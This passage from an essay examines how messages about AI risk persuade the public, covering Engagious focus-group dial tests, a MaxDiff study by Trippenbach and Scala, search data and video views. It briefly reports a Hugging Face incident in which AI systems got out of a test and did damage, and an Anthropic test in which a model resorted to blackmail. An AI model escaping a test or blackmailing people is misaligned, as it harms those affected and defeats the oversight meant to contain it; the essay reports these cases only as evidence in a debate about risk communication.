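The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In these "dial tests", participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. In late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

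For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

This makes sense because the incident, unlike the paperclip maximizer, is evidence. It shows that AI systems can get out of a test and do damage, whereas to accept an executive's warning, people have to trust someone who is selling the product. But one incident with limited damage doesn't show that AI could defeat a determined attempt to stop it, and the participants heard about it from a script designed to persuade them.

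Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or their scores. The incident probably caused much of the change, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the summary.

The August participants compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which probably encouraged these comparisons. Engagious doesn't mention anyone bringing up Midas or paperclips. People already have several pictures of AI out of control, mostly from films in which the machine turns on its makers.

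### Acting on it

A person's belief about AI may not affect what they do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tried to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

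The study used maximum difference scaling, in which each person saw 15 different sets of four messages and chose the most and least persuasive message in each set. This prevents people from giving every message a high rating, as AI Impacts' participants could have done with the music argument. Messages about jobs and children ranked as the most persuasive, and messages about existential risk ranked last.

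The result shows only the messages' relative appeal. Respondents had to choose the strongest and weakest of the four messages, whether all or none would persuade them to sign a petition. Existential risk could therefore come last even if it motivated many people. The method also records what people say would make them act, and people who say they would sign a petition may not do so.

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The study tested only three messages on the theme, and a better-written one might have done better.

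The results suggest that a story does not always work better than a plain statement. One of the mental health messages was a very short story in which someone says that AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. This doesn't contradict the finding about vivid victims, because that experiment measured concern and this one was about action.

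Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak response to existential risk by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. If people avoid thinking about death, a comic example like paperclips might help them listen or give them an excuse to laugh off the danger.

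The researchers, Trippenbach and Scala, are also campaigners who work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as "a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety". They want a public movement that starts with concerns about jobs and children and leads to rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Their test supports the strategy they recommend, which is a reason for caution. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to find that the public doesn't respond to it.

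The closest measure of real behavior in their paper is Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed very low after the 2023 statement in which leading researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that searches are a crude measure, and someone who searches for AI regulation may take no further action.

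Online view counts are an even less reliable guide. One video about Anthropic's blackmail test flopped until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views, but that number doesn't show whether viewers understood the experiment, believed that it mattered or did anything afterward.

People may also support precautions without believing in the catastrophe. In Field's survey, 77 percent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Engagious found in July that members of the public supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.
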